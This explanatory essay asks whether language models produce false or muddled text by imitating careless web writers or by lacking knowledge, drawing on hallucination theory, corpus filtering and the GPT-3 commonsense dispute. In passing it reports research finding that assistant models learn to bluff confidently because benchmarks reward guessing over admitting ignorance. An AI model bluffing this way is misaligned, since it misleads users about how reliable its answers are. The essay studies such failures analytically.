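# Why language models write badly: imitation of poor web writing or missing knowledge of the subject

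## How a language model learns from web text, and four ways a passage goes wrong

A language model is a program that estimates how probable any stretch of text is and writes by choosing one probable piece after another. Developers train these programs on very large collections of text, mostly web pages. Specialists wrote some of those pages, and people repeating something they half remembered wrote others. The finished model usually writes fluently, but it occasionally produces a passage that is muddled or false.

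There are two competing explanations for why a language model writes badly. On the *imitation account*, the model could write better but predicts what a poor writer would put next. On the *missing-knowledge account*, it has not learned the subject, or cannot combine and keep track of what it has learned. If the model could have done better, a different prompt may be enough to get better text out of it, but no prompt will draw out something it never learned. Researchers use the term elicitation for getting a model to show an ability or fact it already has.

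### Next-token prediction and the loss

A language model predicts text one token at a time, and a token is a word or part of one. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of the name DEEPSEEK, which a model receives as the four tokens D, EEP, SEE and K. At each position in a training document, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. Training then adjusts the model's internal numbers to raise the probability of the token that came next.

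The quantity that training pushes down is the cross-entropy loss:

L(p̂) = E<sub>x∼p</sub>[−log p̂(x)]

Here x is a document from the training distribution p, and p̂(x) is the probability the model assigns to it. Since p̂(x) is a product of token probabilities, the loss on a document is a sum with one term per token. With natural logarithms, a token that the model gave probability 0.5 adds 0.69 to the loss, and a token it gave probability 0.01 adds 4.6.

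The formula does not measure whether text is true or well written. Suppose that a half-finished sentence appears many times on the web, and that 70% of writers complete it with a popular error and 30% with the correct statement. A model that matches those shares has an average loss of 0.61. A model that assigns a probability of 99% to the correct statement and 1% to the error has an average loss of 3.23. The loss is lowest when the model matches the writers' shares exactly, so training moves the second model toward the error.

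An early benchmark, *TruthfulQA* (2021), asks questions that people often answer falsely, so the standard training objective gives models no incentive to answer them correctly. The paper therefore describes the low scores of models at the time as unsurprising. It reports the same problem in GPT-3 models that trained on public code from GitHub and learned to write buggy code.

*Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (Gao, Wettig and colleagues, 2025) describes ordinary training as processing all documents as equivalent samples. In its example, the web contains both biographies of Apple's Tim Cook and the joke that "Tim doesn't cook anymore". The training loss does treat these documents alike, but the trained model may not. A document's wording reveals a good deal about its origin, and a model that uses those clues predicts the text better. *Author inference* is a model's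 implicit estimate, from the text so far, of what kind of writer is writing and how competent that writer is.

### What web corpora contain

Most open training collections start from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Paris et al. (2026), in *Measuring What the Crawler Sees*, list nine corpora that derive from it, and observe that they compete on filtering. Dolma 3 is a well-documented recent case. The Allen Institute for AI built it for its Olmo 3 models, and Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, report how many web documents survived each step:

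| Step | Documents left |
|---|---|
| Common Crawl snapshots up to the end of 2024 | 252.6 billion |
| After rule-based filters | 38.8 billion |
| After removal of exact copies | 12.8 billion |
| After removal of near-copies | 9.8 billion |
| After removal of repeated passages | 9.7 billion |

The rules remove known spam and adult sites, pages that are too short or too long, pages full of symbols or internal repetition, stock spam phrases, and non-English text. A small classifier then gives each remaining page a quality score. It was trained to distinguish instruction-and-answer data, a web forum's explanations for beginners, and chats with AI assistants, which served as positive examples, from a sample of less strictly filtered web text. A high score therefore means, roughly, that a page resembles an answer to a question.

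The team sorted the pages into 24 topics and 20 quality tiers and sampled more heavily from the upper tiers. In their example curve, they drop the bottom 40% of a topic and include the top 5% seven times. In the final mix of 5.93 trillion tokens, web pages from Common Crawl make up 76.1%, academic PDFs 13.6% and code about 7%. Wikipedia and Wikibooks together make up 0.04%.

None of these steps checks whether a claim is true, so a tidy page that repeats a common mistake can pass all of them, and a correct explanation in broken English may get a low score.

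Other recent pipelines are similar. *JoyAI-LLM Flash* (2026) combines rules, removal of duplicates and two language models fine-tuned to judge quality. *OPEN-1B* (2026) uses a mix of about 450 billion tokens, roughly 80% of it web text, and relies mostly on the filters already applied to earlier corpora. Dolma 3 is no longer the newest open corpus, because MBZUAI (2026), a university in Abu Dhabi, released its K2 Horizon models with their training data in September 2026.

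It is unclear whether strict filtering always helps. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) compared unfiltered Common Crawl text with five filtered versions. Models with at least 330 million parameters eventually did better on the unfiltered text, given enough passes over the data. However, the largest pool held about 10 billion tokens, about one six-hundredth the size of the Dolma 3 mix, so the result may not apply to large models.

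### Form and content

The form of a text is its grammar, order and clarity, and its content is what it says and whether that is true. A text can easily be good in one and bad in the other. For example, a non-native speaker's forum post can be clumsy but correct, and a polished article can be wrong throughout.

Language models learn spelling more easily than arbitrary facts. Kalai and colleagues compare a misspelt greeting ("Greatings. How kan eye help?") with a false birthday for a named person. Spelling follows patterns that a model can learn from any text, and models rarely misspell. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model has no basis for giving the right date unless it appeared in the training text. By this reasoning, models ordinarily fail by producing fluent falsehoods, and smooth prose is weak evidence that a model has learned the subject.

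Researchers can also change form while holding content nearly fixed. Yu and Xiong (2026), in *RePro*, trained a small model to rewrite web pages into better training text, rewarding it both for higher quality and for staying faithful to the original. In a sample of 30,000 pages, the rewritten versions supported 95% of the originals' key points and omitted or contradicted the rest. However, the quality score they used as a reward mixes form and content, because it combines criteria such as coherence and novelty of knowledge into one number.

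*Incoherence* means that a passage contradicts itself, drifts from its line of reasoning, or makes claims that do not fit together. Drifting is mostly a fault of form, but a contradiction is also a fault of content, because at least one of the claims must be false.

### Base models, assistant models and temperature

A *base model* is a model that developers have trained only to predict the next token. An *assistant model* is a base model that they have trained further to answer users, with example answers and with ratings or rewards. The base stage took over 90% of all computing for Olmo 3. The developers then trained the assistant versions on example answers, on pairs of better and worse answers, and by reinforcement learning, which rewards answers that pass a check.

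In practice the boundary is blurred. After the main training run, Ettinger and colleagues trained the Olmo 3 base model on another 100 billion tokens of selected text, about 6% of it instruction data and about 8% worked reasoning. The model was still only predicting tokens, but some of them came from text in the style of an assistant. A bad habit in a recent base model may therefore not come from the open web.

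A program generates text by drawing a token from the model's probabilities, appending it, and repeating. Raising the *temperature* T makes less probable tokens more likely to be drawn. The program replaces each probability p<sub>i</sub> by p<sub>i</sub><sup>1/T</sup> and rescales so that the total is 1. Three candidate tokens at 80%, 15% and 5% keep those values at T = 1, but move to about 96%, 3% and 0.4% at T = 0.5, and to about 59%, 26% and 15% at T = 2. Many programs also exclude the least probable tokens. When Gao and colleagues tested their models for toxic text, they sampled at a temperature of 0.7 and drew only from the most probable tokens that together held 90% of the probability.

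### One bad paragraph and four possible causes

The following paragraph is invented, but a model could plausibly produce it when someone asks how a wing works:

> An aircraft wing produces lift because of it's shape. The upper surface is more curved, so air passing over the top has further to go and must speed up to meet the air from below at the trailing edge. Faster air has lower pressure, and the higher pressure underneath pushes the wing up. This is why pilots raise the nose at low speed: the air above the wing is then moving slower than the air below, which increases the lift.

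"It's" should be "its". The second sentence repeats a popular misconception. Air does move faster above a lifting wing, but it doesn't have to meet the air from below at the trailing edge, and in fact it gets there first. The last sentence contradicts the explanation before it, because it describes slower air above the wing as a source of lift.

**Imitation of poor writing.** All three faults are common on the web. Many people write "it's" for "its", and the story of the two streams of air meeting again has circulated for decades. The first slip may also make the later ones more likely, because text containing "it's shape" looks more like the work of a careless writer, and a model that performs author inference would raise the probability of careless continuations. Kalai and colleagues call the simplest version of this problem "garbage in, garbage out" and cite several studies in which models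 reproduced errors from their training data.

**Missing knowledge.** Here the model has no better explanation of lift, or it cannot keep track of which stream of air was faster. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) shows that such errors can arise without any bad writing to imitate. The paper assumes training data with no false statements and a model whose probabilities are calibrated, meaning that they match real frequencies as a good weather forecaster's do. The model must still state falsehoods about arbitrary facts, which follow from no pattern, at a rate close to the share of those facts that occur exactly once in the data. If 20% of the birthdays in a corpus appear exactly once, we should expect a base model to get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

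The later paper derives this from a more general link between classifying statements and generating them. Any language model can be used to classify statements as valid or invalid, by accepting those to which it gives more than a certain probability. If that classifier is often wrong, the model must give substantial probability to invalid statements. Under the paper's assumptions, the model produces false output at a rate at least roughly twice the classifier's error rate.

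I think the theorem about rare facts explains little about the wing example, because aerodynamics is systematic and many pages explain it correctly. Kalai and Vempala find no statistical reason for pretraining to cause errors on systematic facts. The better parallel is a case where a model has all the pieces of an answer but fails to put them together. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in DEEPSEEK, and in ten trials it answered 2 or 3. DeepSeek-R1, a related model that works through problems step by step before answering, spelled the word out and counted one.

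**Sampling error.** In the last sentence, the model may have given "faster" a probability of 95% and "slower" 3%, then drawn "slower". It then had to continue from a word it had rated improbable, and "which increases the lift" finishes the sentence smoothly. The survey *Large Language Models Hallucination* (2025) describes how one early wrong token can set off a chain of further errors. One reason is that the model always continues genuine text in training, but in use it continues its own text, including any mistakes. Small risks also add up. If each token had an independent 1% chance of being a bad draw, fewer than one in a hundred 500-token passages would contain no bad draws.

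**Habits acquired in assistant training.** The paragraph is confident throughout and adds an unnecessary practical application. Kalai and colleagues argue that models learn to bluff because the usual tests reward guessing. When a correct answer earns one point and "I don't know" earns none, a guess with a 20% chance of being right earns 0.2 points on average. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for admitting ignorance. They also reprint OpenAI's figures for GPT-4, whose confidence on multiple-choice questions closely matched its accuracy before reinforcement learning and less closely afterwards. This explains the missing "I am not sure" better than it explains the false physics. However, according to the same paper, assistant training also reduces some common misconceptions.

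All four explanations fit the text, and different faults in the same paragraph may have different causes. Telling the explanations apart requires information from outside the text, such as the probabilities the model assigned at the word "slower". A 3% probability for "slower" would suggest an unlucky draw. An even split between "slower" and "faster" is harder to interpret, because it could come from a model that has lost track or from one that is predicting a mixture of careful and careless writers.

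Repeating the question also helps identify the cause. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Adam Kalai's birthday, with the instruction to answer only if it knew, and got three different wrong dates. This variation suggests that the model had no date to retrieve. If a model tells the story of the meeting air streams every time, an unlucky draw is no longer a plausible cause, but the other three remain. The next test is to change the prompt, for instance by presenting the question as part of an aerodynamics textbook. A correct answer would be good evidence that the model already had the knowledge, while a wrong one would be much weaker evidence that it didn't, since another prompt might have worked.

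Both accounts can also apply to the same case. If nearly every page on wings in the corpus gave the popular explanation, the model would have had little chance to learn anything else. It would be repeating poor writers, and it would also lack the knowledge to do better.

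## Theory: what an exact predictor of mixed-quality writing would produce

An *exact predictor* is an idealised model whose probabilities match its training text so closely that further training could not lower its loss. No such model exists, but the idea separates imitation from missing knowledge as explanations for bad writing. An exact predictor has learned everything it can from its training text, so if it writes badly, it is imitating bad writing in that text.

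### The mixture formula

Sort the authors of a corpus into kinds, such as careful and careless, and let a stand for any one kind. If x<sub>1:t</sub> is the text so far, the probability of the next token is

p(x<sub>t+1</sub> | x<sub>1:t</sub>) = Σ<sub>a</sub> p(a | x<sub>1:t</sub>) · p(x<sub>t+1</sub> | a, x<sub>1:t</sub>)

The author factor, p(a | x<sub>1:t</sub>), is the probability that an author of kind a wrote the text so far. The continuation factor, p(x<sub>t+1</sub> | a, x<sub>1:t</sub>), is how often such an author would put this token next. Bayes' rule gives the author factor:

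p(a | x<sub>1:t</sub>) ∝ p(a) · p(x<sub>1</sub> | a) · p(x<sub>2</sub> | a, x<sub>1</sub>) ⋯ p(x<sub>t</sub> | a, x<sub>1:t−1</sub>)

An exact predictor first weights each kind of author by its share of the corpus, p(a), then raises or lowers that weight after each token according to how likely that kind of author was to write it.

Several papers use versions of this formula. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) includes a hidden variable for anything the author had that the model lacks, such as an intention or private information. *Entailment Semantics Can Be Extracted from an Ideal Language Model* (Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen, 2022) averages over what authors believe about the world. In its example, a remark about swinging swords long ago is more probable from a Viking hero than from a Reddit user reviewing a coffee maker. *SoK* (2023), a survey of memorization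 in language models, sums over writing styles, with one term per author. It also reports that, under some technical conditions, a long enough prompt can make a model follow any single style in the mixture.

The formula is an identity of probability theory that holds for any corpus and any way of sorting its writers, so it is not evidence for the imitation account. Developers train a model only on the left-hand side, as Ortega and colleagues point out, and the network need not compute the right-hand side in separate steps, but predicting well seems to require a similar computation. In *Language Models as Agent Models*, Andreas (2022) imagines a model completing a sentence that presents evidence that rutabagas are sentient. To continue plausibly, the model has to predict what else a person with this rare and false belief would write.

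### A model that knows every answer

Suppose that careful authors wrote 30% of a corpus and get 95% of their claims right, while careless authors wrote the other 70% and get 60% right. For simplicity, each author's claims are independent of one another. An exact predictor of this corpus knows every answer, in the sense that it can tell which claim a careful author would make. Its first claim is true with probability

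0.3 × 0.95 + 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.705

It therefore starts with a false claim 29.5% of the time. What it writes next depends on the text so far:

| Text so far | Probability that the author is careful | Probability that the next claim is true |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 30% | 70.5% |
| One true claim | 40% | 74% |
| Five true claims | 81% | 88% |
| One error | 5% | 62% |
| Two errors | 0.7% | 60% |
| A reliable statement that the author is careful | 100% | 95% |

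One error changes the predictor's estimate of whether the author is careful more than one true claim does, because careless authors make eight times as many errors as careful ones, but careful authors make only about 1.6 times as many true claims as careless ones.

The errors also cluster. If each claim had an independent 70.5% chance of being true, only 3% of ten-claim passages would contain no errors. The exact predictor writes such passages 18% of the time, nearly all of them in the manner of a careful author. (Low temperature would suppress many of the errors, if careless authors make different ones.)

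*larger language models may disappoint you [or, an eternally unfinished draft]* (nost, 2021) describes much of language modelling as "figuring out which capabilities you're not supposed to reveal right now". On this view, a model has learned much more than ordinary prompts reveal. nost abandoned the post as a draft and no longer fully endorses it, but the worked example supports this point. A tester who gave the exact predictor no information about the author would measure 70.5% accuracy in a model that can reach 95%.

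A model that has not learned the answer to a question might assign a 5% probability to each of 20 candidates. A statement that the author is careful implies that the author would answer correctly, but it doesn't identify the correct answer, so the probabilities stay the same. The statement may still lead the model to give a wrong answer in cleaner prose, perhaps with a date and a citation.

Many real cases probably lie in between. If a model knows half of the answers in a field and guesses among 20 candidates for the rest, the cue raises its accuracy from about 38% to 50%, which is half the gain of the fully informed model. We should therefore expect a modest response to a cue when both accounts are partly right.

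### Slips in the model's own text

If each step of a passage succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, and mistakes cannot be repaired, the chance that all t steps succeed is p<sup>t</sup>. At 99% per step, 100 steps all succeed about 37% of the time. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) uses this model to calculate the number of steps at which the chance of complete success falls to s, which is ln s / ln p. That chance falls to 50% after about 69 steps at 99% accuracy per step, and after about 693 at 99.9%.

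Neither assumption fits prose very well. A writer can correct a mistake in the next sentence, which makes p<sup>t</sup> too low. But a mistake also changes the probabilities of everything after it, which can make p<sup>t</sup> too high.

An error affects both factors in the mixture formula. It shifts the author factor toward careless authors, as in the table above. The shift is largest when the prompt has made a careful author likely but not certain. Suppose a prompt raises the probability of a careful author from 30% to 90%. The first claim is then true with probability 91.5%, but the probability that the next claim is true falls to 79% after one error and 64% after two.

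The continuation factor changes because authors of every kind usually stand by what they have written. *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) describes a model that does not know who wrote a research paper and guesses "Maxwell". The people who wrote such sentences in the training text mostly knew the author's name. The model therefore continues as if Maxwell were the author and repeats the guess as fact, even if none of the writers it learned from were careless.

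*How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* (Zhang, Press and colleagues, 2023) reports errors of this kind in assistant models. The researchers built three sets of questions on which ChatGPT and GPT-4 often gave a wrong answer and then supported it with a false claim. When they asked about such claims separately, ChatGPT identified 67% of its own mistakes and GPT-4 identified 87%. Most of the false claims therefore did not come from missing knowledge. They need not have come from imitating an incompetent writer either, because a competent writer who has committed to an answer will also look for reasons to support it.

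Ortega and colleagues argue that a model makes a logical mistake when it treats its own tokens as evidence in this way. In their example, one of two boxes holds a prize, and an expert who knows which one always opens it. A model trained on the expert's choices, but not told where the prize is, picks a box at random. It then predicts with certainty that this box holds the prize, because the box the expert opened always did in the training data, even though the correct probability is still one half.

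The proposed remedy is to leave the model's own tokens out of the author factor while keeping them in the text. In the worked example, this would raise the probability that the next claim is true after the model makes an error from 62% to 70.5%.

At temperature 1, an exact predictor's errors do not make its writing worse on average as the passage goes on. Its errors lower its estimate of the author's reliability and its true claims raise it, and on average the two effects cancel (0.705 × 0.742 + 0.295 × 0.618 ≈ 0.705). Quality declines along the passage only if the model makes errors more often than the authors did, for example because the temperature is high or its probabilities are inaccurate. The passage then contains more signs of a careless author than text from the corpus would.

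Sinha and colleagues measured such a deterioration. They gave models a dictionary that assigned numbers to common words, then named one word per turn, whose number the model had to add to a running total. The task needs no outside knowledge or planning. All but the smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn, but by turn 15 even the best Qwen3 or Gemma3 model tested, which had 32 billion parameters, had made an error in more than half of its runs.

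The researchers then rewrote the record of earlier turns so that a chosen share of the answers were wrong. The more errors they inserted, the less accurate the models were at turn 100. Larger models stayed more accurate as the record grew longer, but errors in it still lowered their accuracy. The errors had no such effect on Qwen3 models that reason before answering, even when every earlier answer was wrong.

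The study suggests that the models drift toward a personality that makes errors, which would be author inference. But a model could learn from the record that the right response to a word is a number that doesn't match the sum. That would be learning a task from bad examples, and the experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

Douglas and colleagues derive another limitation, which applies even when someone asks the model to succeed. In their card game, a player chooses a diamond or a heart in each of three rounds. Three diamonds always win, a heart in the first round wins half the time, and everything else loses. Among random players who won, two thirds had started with a heart, because most players who started with a diamond chose a heart later and lost. A model that predicts what winners do will therefore usually start with a heart, even though it would play perfectly after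 starting with a diamond.

Similarly, a model asked for an excellent essay might avoid an ambitious argument because most people who begin one fail to finish it well. More training on the same data would not solve this, but the paper proves for a simplified setting, and demonstrates in small games, that training the model repeatedly on its own outputs would help. Assistant training includes steps of this kind, so the paper's results about the problem apply most directly to base models.

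### Errors from error-free text

If every statement in the training text were true, an exact predictor would make no false ones. It would also need a prohibitive amount of data. Kalai and colleagues prove what happens to models that fall short of it, by way of the link between classifying and generating statements. The argument has five steps:

1. Divide all plausible statements into a set V of valid ones and a set E of errors, and assume that the training text comes entirely from V.
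2. Construct a test in which half of the items are statements from the training distribution and half are errors drawn at random from E.
3. Use the language model as the judge. It accepts a statement if its probability for that statement is above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors.
4. Consider the errors that the judge accepts. Each has a probability above 1/|E|, so if the judge accepts a tenth of all errors, the model writes them at least a tenth of the time.
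5. Consider the valid statements that the judge rejects. If they make up a tenth of the training text, the accepted statements make up the other nine tenths. A calibrated model gives the accepted statements about nine tenths of its probability, so about a tenth is left for statements below the threshold. There are few valid statements compared with errors, and they can hold little of this remainder. The errors hold the rest.

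Together these steps give

err ≥ 2 · err<sub>iiv</sub> − |V|/|E| − δ

Here err is the share of the model's output that is false, and err<sub>iiv</sub> is the judge's error rate on the test. The calibration gap δ is the difference between the total probability the model gives to accepted statements and their share of the training text. Training on the usual loss keeps δ small because, if that total were too high, scaling those probabilities down would reduce the loss, and if it were too low, scaling them up would.

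When a person's birthday never appears in the training data, the judge can do no better than chance on statements of that birthday, so its error rate is close to one half. The bound then implies that nearly all the birthdays the model states for such people are wrong.

The number of such people is hard to observe directly, but facts that appear only once can be used to estimate how often questions will concern them. Alan Turing showed that the share of observations that have occurred exactly once is a good estimate of the chance that the next observation will be new. If 20% of the birthday statements in the training data concern people mentioned only once, then about 20% of further birthday questions will concern people not mentioned at all. The model's errors fall on these unmentioned people, though it may have memorised every birthday that appeared once.

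For arbitrary facts of this kind, the exact bound is

err ≥ sr − 2/min|E<sub>c</sub>| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

with a probability of at least 99%. The singleton rate sr is the share of facts seen once, min|E<sub>c</sub>| is the smallest number of wrong answers to any question, and N is the number of training examples. With sr = 20%, 364 wrong dates per person and perfect calibration, the guaranteed error rate is about 8% for a million examples and 18% for a hundred million. The paper also shows that a calibrated model can come close to the bound, so it is nearly as strong as it could be.

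A model can also fail because it cannot represent a pattern in the data. A trigram model, for example, predicts each word from the two before it. "She lost it and was completely out of" and "He lost it and was completely out of" both end in "out of", so the model makes the same prediction for both, although one should continue with "her mind" and the other with "his mind". Kalai and colleagues show that it errs at least half the time. More training examples would not help. Modern models use far more than two words of context, but the same reasoning applies to any pattern they cannot represent.

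The theorem covers only calibrated models. A program that answers a fixed list of questions from a database and otherwise writes "I don't know" makes no errors, but its output does not match the training text.

*Innovation* (2026) points out that in the earlier version of this theory, by Kalai and Vempala, a fact is any statement that the source of the training documents can produce. If the web contains the popular but false story about air meeting again behind a wing, a model that repeats it makes no error by this definition. The theorem therefore covers only errors that come from missing knowledge, and those a model copies from its sources are additional.

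### How far real models fit the theory

The worked example assumes that the model infers the author perfectly, and real models often don't. Andreas quotes a version of GPT-3 continuing a statement that the narrator had never eaten grilled cheese before their mother died. The model added that she always made it for the narrator as a child. Careless authors contradict themselves, but rarely within two sentences about their own childhood. An exact predictor would almost never write this passage, so the model must have failed to keep track of the earlier statement. Andreas thinks that failures to infer a coherent author probably account for a large share of low-quality output. These failures count as missing knowledge, even though the knowledge is about the author rather than the subject.

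In *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* (2023), Joshi, Rando and colleagues looked for author inference inside Alpaca, a small assistant model. They trained a simple classifier to predict whether the model's answer to a question would be truthful, using the model's internal activity while it processed the question. The classifier beat random guessing, scoring about 65% on a measure where 100% is perfect. So this activity contains some information about whether the answer will be truthful before the model writes it, but not much. The classifier may also have detected which questions were hard for the model, although the paper shows that topic alone does not explain the result.

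They add that a model can infer truthfulness across fields only if truthful authors in different fields share recognisable features, such as a formal style. The two-author example assumes that they do. If reliable chemists and reliable historians wrote nothing alike, the model could not use what it had learned about careful writing in chemistry to recognise careful writing in history.

The amount of data is a further problem. Merrill and colleagues calculated how much text it would take to test whether one sentence logically implies another by counting how often sentences occur. For four-word sentences, about 10<sup>10</sup> would be enough, roughly the size of GPT-3's training data. Ten-word sentences would need about ten million times as much. Networks can generalise instead of relying on counts, but Merrill and colleagues doubt that the models of 2022 estimated the probabilities of rare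 sentences well enough for the test. Almost every paragraph is a rare sequence of words, so the same concern applies to a model's estimate of who is writing it.

### What each account predicts

These results suggest four ways to tell the accounts apart. The most direct is to use a prompt that implies a more careful author, as the textbook prompt does for the wing question. A later section covers the measured effects. The prompt must not contain the answer, and if the writing doesn't improve, the model may not have inferred a careful author from the prompt.

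Repeated sampling can show whether the right answer was available to the model. *Hallucination as Commitment Failure*, a 2026 paper on nine Qwen and Llama assistant models, found that in 16% to 47% of wrong outputs, the model had assigned the correct answer a probability of at least 0.2. Over many attempts, such a model should often produce the right answer. However, a model that had only narrowed the answer down to five equally likely candidates would also assign each one 0.2, so these cases don't all show full knowledge.

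Both explanations predict that supplying the relevant facts in the prompt will improve the writing, so an improvement doesn't decide between them. The facts help a model that lacks them, but a model imitating a careless author should also gain something, because even a careless author can copy a fact from the line above. The improvement is stronger evidence of missing knowledge if a cue for better writing has already failed to help. Supplied facts also do little for a model that loses track, as the running-total experiment shows.

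Scores from larger models are the hardest to interpret. With the same data and no cue, a larger model that already knows every answer in the worked example should stay at 70.5%. In practice, larger models also become better at guessing what the writer of a prompt wants, as nost argues, so a higher score reflects both this and real gains in ability.

| Change | Prediction if the model imitates poor writers | Prediction if the model lacks knowledge |
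|---|---|---|
| Better author cue | More true claims, up to the rate of careful authors | Better form, with content as wrong as before |
| Repeated sampling | The true answer appears often, and the wrong ones are mistakes that writers make | Answers to an unlearned arbitrary fact scatter, and are right about as often as guesses |
| Supplied facts | Some gain, because careless writers also copy | A large gain if the facts were missing, and little if the model loses track |
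| Larger model, same data and prompt | Accuracy levels off at that of the corpus, and cues have more effect | Fewer errors, down to a floor set by facts absent from the data |

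## Reading the output: which errors people make and which they do not

Reading a model's output is the oldest way to study its mistakes, and it requires no access to the training data or the model's probabilities. If a model is imitating poor writers, its errors should be ones that people make, so the obvious test is whether a person could have written the faulty passage. Critics and admirers of GPT-2 and GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2019 and 2020, spent several years arguing over such passages.

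### The dispute over GPT-2 and GPT-3

In *GPT-2 and the Nature of Intelligence* (The Gradient, January 2020), the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus listed prompts that GPT-2 had completed badly. The blogger Scott Alexander reprinted nine of them in *My Bet* (2022). In one, somebody puts two trophies on a table and adds another, and GPT-2 gives the total as five. In another, it continues "I grew up in Mykonos. I speak fluent" with "Creole". Marcus concluded that the knowledge GPT-2 had acquired from text was superficial and unreliable.

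That August, Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis published six of GPT-3's failures in *GPT-3, Bloviator* (2020). One prompt describes a person with a bad cold who pours a teaspoon of grape juice into a glass of cranberry juice, cannot smell the result, and drinks it. GPT-3 added: "You are now dead." In another, GPT-3 has a lawyer with stained trousers decide to wear a bathing suit to court. A story about stirring lemonade with a cigarette ends with the founding of the Cremation Association of North America.

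Marcus and Davis took these failures as evidence that GPT-3 did not understand what it wrote. They thought it had learned how people use words in relation to other words but drew no inferences about drinks or courtrooms. GPT-3 wrote that the juice drinker died, they said, because phrases like that often follow sentences like "You are very thirsty. So you drink it."

This is a version of the missing-knowledge account, but it also involves imitation. A writer would use the careless pouring and the blocked nose to set up a poisoning, and a model that follows the plot will kill the drinker. GPT-3 matched the form of such a story but got the content wrong, since no writer would choose grape juice as the poison.

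Marcus and Davis expected GPT-3's defenders to reply that a better prompt would produce the right answer, so they wrote one. It presented the drink as an exercise in identifying dangerous mixtures and offered two options, and GPT-3 correctly chose "safe". They were unimpressed, because nobody can know in advance which wording will work. The correct answer is also weak evidence for the defenders, since a model that picks between two options at random is right half the time.

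In July 2021 nost supported the imitation account, arguing that GPT-3 had to reproduce the mistakes of the writer whose text it was continuing, so a failed prompt might show only that it was predicting an ignorant writer's text. As an example, nost gave five ways a student could get half of a mathematics test wrong. The second column below adds what a tester would probably see if the student took the test again.

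| How the student loses half the marks | What a second attempt would show |
|---|---|
| Knows the techniques for only half of the questions | The same questions go wrong |
| Can do every question, but gets tired or distracted | Errors gather late in the test, whatever the questions are |
| Can do every question, but fails at random | Different questions go wrong |
| Can do every question, but stumbles over some wordings | "Find X" succeeds where "solve for X" failed |
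| Plays a consistent character whose ability is not fixed in advance | One stray mistake leads to more of the same kind |

According to nost, people usually fail in the first two ways, and language models constantly fail in the other three. The missing-knowledge account corresponds to the first row and the imitation account to the last. All five students get the same mark, so a score of 50% does not distinguish the two accounts.

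The same post contains good evidence against a pure imitation account. nost, who no longer endorses the whole post, reproduced a GPT-3 sample that begins as a nearly exact copy of the Wikipedia article on the sixth Harry Potter film. The plot summary then goes wrong when Bellatrix kills Dumbledore and Harry later wakes up to find him in the hospital wing. The text ends with a short film review praising the action and humour, followed by the word "Advertisements". According to nost, "No one would have written this", even as satire or experimental fiction.

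The sample was exceptional, and nost had to search for it. In nost's experience, larger models wrote for longer before failing in this way, but their failures were just as senseless.

Alexander drew a more optimistic lesson from the same history, arguing that a larger model of the same kind would soon correct each failure on Marcus's lists. He tried the old prompts on a newer version of GPT-3 and judged its answers correct on between five and seven of the nine GPT-2 prompts. On the prompts from 2020, he scored it 4.5 out of six. This time, the drinker in the juice prompt took a sip to find out whether grape juice spoils the taste of cranberry juice.

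Alexander also argued that some of the failures were not really errors. Both models had continued "I grew up in Trenton. I speak fluent" with "Spanish". Marcus expected "English", since Trenton is in New Jersey. But Americans rarely tell each other, in English, that they speak English, so a writer who mentions a fluent language probably means a different one. "Spanish" was therefore a good prediction of what a person would write, and looked wrong only to a reader who treated the sentence as a reasoning problem. When Alexander's prompt instead said that someone grew up in Trenton and left their most likely first language to be filled in, the model answered "English".

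In a reply Alexander quotes in *Somewhat Contra Marcus on AI Scaling*, Marcus agreed that a correct answer to any given example had become more likely, but saw no reason to think the underlying problem had gone away.

Davis and Marcus (2022), in *Experiments in Commonsense Reasoning in GPT-3*, then repeated their whole set of examples on the newer model:

| Year | Tests | Success | Failure | Flawed |
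|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 157 | 45% | 45% | 10% |
| 2022 | 80 | 50% | 40% | 10% |

They pointed out that Alexander had retested only the prompts GPT-3 had failed, so he could detect improvement but not decline. If GPT-3 passed each prompt at random 45% of the time, it would pass an average of 2.7 of the six on a second attempt without having improved. Some answers did get worse. In 2020 the model correctly said that seven frogs are on a log after two of six leave and three join, but in 2022 it said five.

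Neither percentage measures how often GPT-3 failed in ordinary use, because Davis and Marcus designed the original prompts to be difficult and left out any that a game built on GPT-3 had answered sensibly in a trial.

The change in the kind of error is more informative than the change in the score. Davis and Marcus found that the newer model gave far fewer bizarre answers, mostly stayed on the subject, and made subtler errors. In one example, an astronaut on the Moon looks toward the Earth during a solar eclipse on Earth. The model wrote that she sees a black disk where the sun should be, but she would see the Moon's shadow on the Earth. Many people would make this mistake. But in a story about a bowl of cold tomato soup, the model still went on to describe the soup as too hot for the diner's fingers.

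In 2023 the LessWrong forum post *GPT 4 solves Gary Marcus induced flubs* reported that GPT-4 had correctly answered all 15 prompts in Alexander's article. The prompts and the criticism of them had been on the web for some time by then, and one commenter suspected that they were in the training data. Another reported changing a couple of the examples and finding that GPT-4 did just as well.

Alexander's prediction held for these examples. But larger models are also better at guessing what a prompt is for, so his success does not show which of the two accounts is correct.

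### How much a human-like error can show

A model that predicted human writing exactly would almost never make an error that no person makes, so such an error is strong evidence that imitation is not the whole explanation. An error that people do make is much weaker evidence for imitation, because a model that doesn't know the subject can make the same mistake as a person who doesn't.

If a model outputs that Sydney is the capital of Australia, it may have copied the many people who believe this. Or it may never have learned the answer and inferred Sydney because capitals are often the largest cities in their countries. Many people presumably made the mistake by the same reasoning, so we cannot tell from the output which happened.

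Suppose, for illustration, that 98% of the errors from a model that imitates poor writing are ones people make, with unlucky sampling causing the rest, and that the figure is 50% for a model that lacks knowledge of the subject. An error that people don't make would then be much stronger evidence than one that they do, since it would favour missing knowledge by 25 to one, while an error that people make would favour imitation by only about two to one.

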